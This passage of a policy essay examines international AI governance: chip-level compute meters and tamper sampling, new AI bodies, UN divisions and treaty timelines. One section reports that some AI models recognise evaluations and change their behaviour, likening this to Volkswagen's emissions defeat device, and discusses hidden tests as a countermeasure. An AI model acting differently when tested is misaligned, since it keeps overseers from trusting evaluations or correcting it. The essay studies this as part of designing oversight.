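To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Governments could require them to identify large customers, as banks must. But a customer could divide a training run among several cloud companies, and these records do not cover chips that a developer or an army keeps in its own buildings. A treaty would probably need meters on the chips themselves, and Ansari compares three designs for these.

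| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small blocks across the chip | Each block has an allowance of computation, which runs down until the owner gets a new licence | The blocks are exposed, with no single protective case |
| A separate "guarantee processor" | A processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip | Everything depends on one part, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |
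| Counters already in Nvidia's H100 chips | Inspectors would use the chip's own counts of operations and power use | Owners can reach the counters through the chip's built-in software |

Each of the small blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The existing counters are the cheapest option, and Ansari suggests using them where cloud companies cooperate, and using guarantee processors where inspectors need more certainty. Researchers whom Ansari cites found no working prototype of an on-chip meter.

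A government with good laboratories could probably defeat any of these devices, given enough time. Ansari replies that the devices only need to make tampering visible, as the IAEA's seals do. Inspectors could take away randomly chosen chips and check them for tampering. If a state had altered 1 per cent of its chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling works only at sites the inspectors know about, a limit that also applied in Iraq.

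Time may be a bigger obstacle than tampering. The estimates for development and deployment add up to between five and a half and eight years before meters are widespread, and the chips already in use have none. Ansari warns that advanced chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than that. Governments would therefore have to pay for the engineering well before they agreed on a treaty that used it.

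### Models that can recognise a test

Some recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, whereas uranium gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure, the usual remedy for secrecy, does not work on such models. It contrasts them with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts no better than untrained volunteers, and its method is a trade secret, but a statistician could assess it if the company revealed how it worked. An inspector with a frontier model's weights and training records might still not know how it would behave outside a test.

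Rost used six criteria to rate six ways of overseeing AI systems, from the oversight of sentencing tools to frontier developers' voluntary promises. Of these criteria, people's ability to challenge decisions that affect them came under strain more consistently than overseers' ability to correct or stop the system. Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses. He acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effects of capability from those of weak institutions, because the most capable systems also have some of the weakest institutions.

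Regulators have already dealt with products that recognise tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, without knowing how the software worked. AI inspectors could study models in ordinary use, or hide tests among real tasks. These methods would help less with a model that misbehaved only in rare situations, or did serious damage before its release.

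Inspectors can also answer easier questions, such as whether a developer protects its weights, follows its own testing plan and can shut a system down. The US Food and Drug Administration shows how much a regulator can do when it understands the product. It reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. But most were narrow systems that its staff could assess, and none used generative AI. Inspectors who know less than the developers could probably catch a careless company, but they could not certify that a frontier model is safe.

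### When companies build the technology

Treaties bind governments, but companies own the most capable AI models. Even Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary agreements with these companies to test their models, as Ansari notes, and a company can stop cooperating when a rival gets ahead.

The objection that AI developers are private companies is the weakest of the five. Chemical manufacturers, airlines and most banks are private too, and international rules reach them through national law. The United States briefly did something similar for AI with an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above a threshold. The order suggested that such a rule was workable, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer wanted to cheat. It ended in January 2025 because a new president revoked it, not because the government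 was unable to regulate the companies.

The objection is stronger if it concerns companies' influence. A government that depends on a few developers for economic growth, cyber defence and military software may not want to restrain them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued in November 2026 that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers were held to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But makers were often held to account only after a disaster. The United States began requiring evidence that new medicines were safe only in 1938, after a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people.

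### Months of progress, years of negotiation

For each task, the table shows how long states took to complete it and how much the compute used to train frontier models would grow in that time if it kept doubling every six months.

| Task | Time | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, after Chernobyl | 6 months | 2 times |
| UN scientific panel on AI, from its creation to its first report | Almost 11 months | 3 to 4 times |
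| Intelsat, from the law creating Comsat to the first agreements | 2 years | 16 times |
| ICAO's aircraft-tracking standard, after the loss of MH370 | 4 years and 8 months | About 650 times |
| IAEA's Additional Protocol, after the discoveries in Iraq | 6 years | About 4,000 times |
| Montreal Protocol, from signing to the end of most CFC use in richer countries | 8 years and 4 months | About 100,000 times |

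A rule based on today's models could easily be obsolete by the time it takes effect. The last column is not a forecast, however, because money and electricity may run short. A model trained with twice the compute is also not twice as dangerous.

The response to Chernobyl shows that states can move much faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and in September governments adopted a treaty requiring early warning of such accidents. It took effect on 27 October. The treaty imposed a narrow duty, and every government in Europe had just learned why it was needed. The IAEA had also published guidelines on the subject the year before, so negotiators had a starting point. Officials could prepare similar guidelines on AI incidents now.

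Existing bodies can also update their rules quickly, as members of the Montreal Protocol do through adjustments. Neither method would make chip meters available sooner. The speed of AI development is therefore a stronger objection to treaties that depend on new equipment than to those that only require governments to share information.

### Governments fear different things

States accepted nuclear inspections partly because most of them feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and governments worry about different problems. Many developing countries are more concerned about being left without AI than about AI escaping human control. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants called for frontier models to stay under human control and for shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral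 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agency that had to deal with all these concerns would struggle to set priorities.

Governments have not always needed complete agreement to act. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. They began with partial cuts and deepened them as the evidence improved. States can also agree on a narrow rule while disagreeing about the larger danger. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither government can check whether the other complies.

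Governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. This is probably the strongest objection to an AI inspectorate with powers like the IAEA's, and better verification technology would not remove it. A duty to report incidents would suit governments whether they expect many incidents or few, but a limit on training would require a country to give up something it may consider safe and valuable.

### Four AI bodies and what they have copied

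On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China had proposed it a year earlier. The other founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and many African and Asian states. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The United States did not sign.

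The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization will be an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The city government's announcement, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes broad aims such as safe and equitable development, but leaves out members' dues, voting rights and the conditions for the agreement to take effect. These details will largely determine whether its partners can outvote China.

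So far the organisation looks more like a way to share AI's benefits than an inspectorate. At a conference in Shanghai the day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed defining national security too broadly in AI, while the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Poorer countries may gain more from training and cheap models than from inspections, but they would also become more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

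The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings for governments, companies and civil society. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the same resolution as the UN's scientific panel, to discuss policy and build consensus, according to the UN. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and a second is planned for New York in 2027. Like the Internet Governance Forum, the Dialogue makes no binding rules.

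A third body links national AI institutes, the government teams that test models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China. Members have tested the same models in several languages and compared their results, which helps show whether a difference comes from the model or the test. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It is closest to the Basel Committee, although most AI institutes, unlike bank supervisors, can only advise companies and not give them orders.

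After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced that the United States and China would set up their own channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue.

| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | How it decides | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Not in the signing announcement | Not in the signing announcement | Not in the signing announcement |
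| UN Global Dialogue | UN members, with companies and civil society | No secure funds for poorer countries to attend, according to Zambia | Discussion aimed at consensus | No binding rules to break |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Governments fund their own institutes | Voluntary cooperation | No penalties |
| US–China incident channel | Two states | Each government | Each decides what to tell the other | No announced penalties |

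An AI channel between the United States and China could fail during a political crisis, when the two governments might need it most, as their older military channels have. The two countries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but China cancelled a meeting in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could reduce this risk by having technical staff speak regularly about minor incidents, so that a call about a serious one would not be unusual.

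### The split at the United Nations

The United States rejects a role for the UN in governing AI. In February 2026 its representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the General Assembly that the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). According to the UN, she objected to both the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. The Trump administration said it would work with like-minded countries instead. In September Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI, and intended to stay ahead.

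China supports a central role for the UN. At the Security Council that month, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and argued that the American position would help some large powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. China's conduct does not fully match its support for the UN, since the Shanghai organisation is separate from it. However, Guterres attended the signing, and the founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

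In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with credible and independent oversight. The next day, he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. His proposal is more specific than most UN language, but it leaves open whether inspectors would have a right of entry. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to pursue the idea.

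The same week, governments voted on a Russian draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every UN member. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour.

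Not all of the 57 countries that voted against were rejecting the UN. EU countries had voted for the panel in February. They opposed this draft because they thought it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. RIA Novosti reported that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, dismissed such arguments as tricks to delay important decisions.

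Some other governments also qualified their votes. Mexico, for example, supported the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Governments had created both by consensus in August 2025. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. Its resolutions on such matters do not bind governments, so the vote mattered mainly as a sign of how hard Guterres's framework would be to negotiate.

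### One agency or several?

In a 2020 paper, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether AI needs one central organisation. A single body could have more political weight and could keep countries from taking a dispute to whichever forum suits them. It would also save governments from sending delegates to many meetings. But it could be slow to establish and hard to change, and, like other very broad bodies, it might settle for weak rules. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than several overlapping ones, because governments might be stuck with it.

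Nuclear governance, the usual model for a single AI agency, has always depended on more than one organisation. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 test, coordinates export controls among 48 governments. A third organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. An "IAEA for AI" would copy only one part of this arrangement.

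Different tasks also need different members. An agreement to put meters in advanced chips could start with the few countries that design and make the chips, whereas a fund for access to AI needs donors and poorer countries. Incident reporting should include as many governments as possible. If one agency did all three jobs, a dispute over money for computing centres could hold up a warning about a dangerous model. Several bodies are also more likely to survive the present political split, since the United States can work with China in private while opposing a UN framework.

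Having several bodies creates other problems. Governments can join the ones that offer benefits and avoid the ones that impose duties, just as countries could buy reactors without joining the NPT. The bodies may also define a serious incident differently, so a developer could report an event in one country and hide it in another. Every additional meeting needs delegates who understand the subject, which burdens small countries disproportionately. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

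For now, separate bodies with shared definitions and test methods are the more realistic option. Guterres's common baselines could serve this purpose even if governments never create a new agency. The national institutes could develop the tests, and governments outside the network could adopt them without accepting foreign inspectors. The United States and China would still have to agree to use the results, because shared methods do not oblige anyone to stop a dangerous project.
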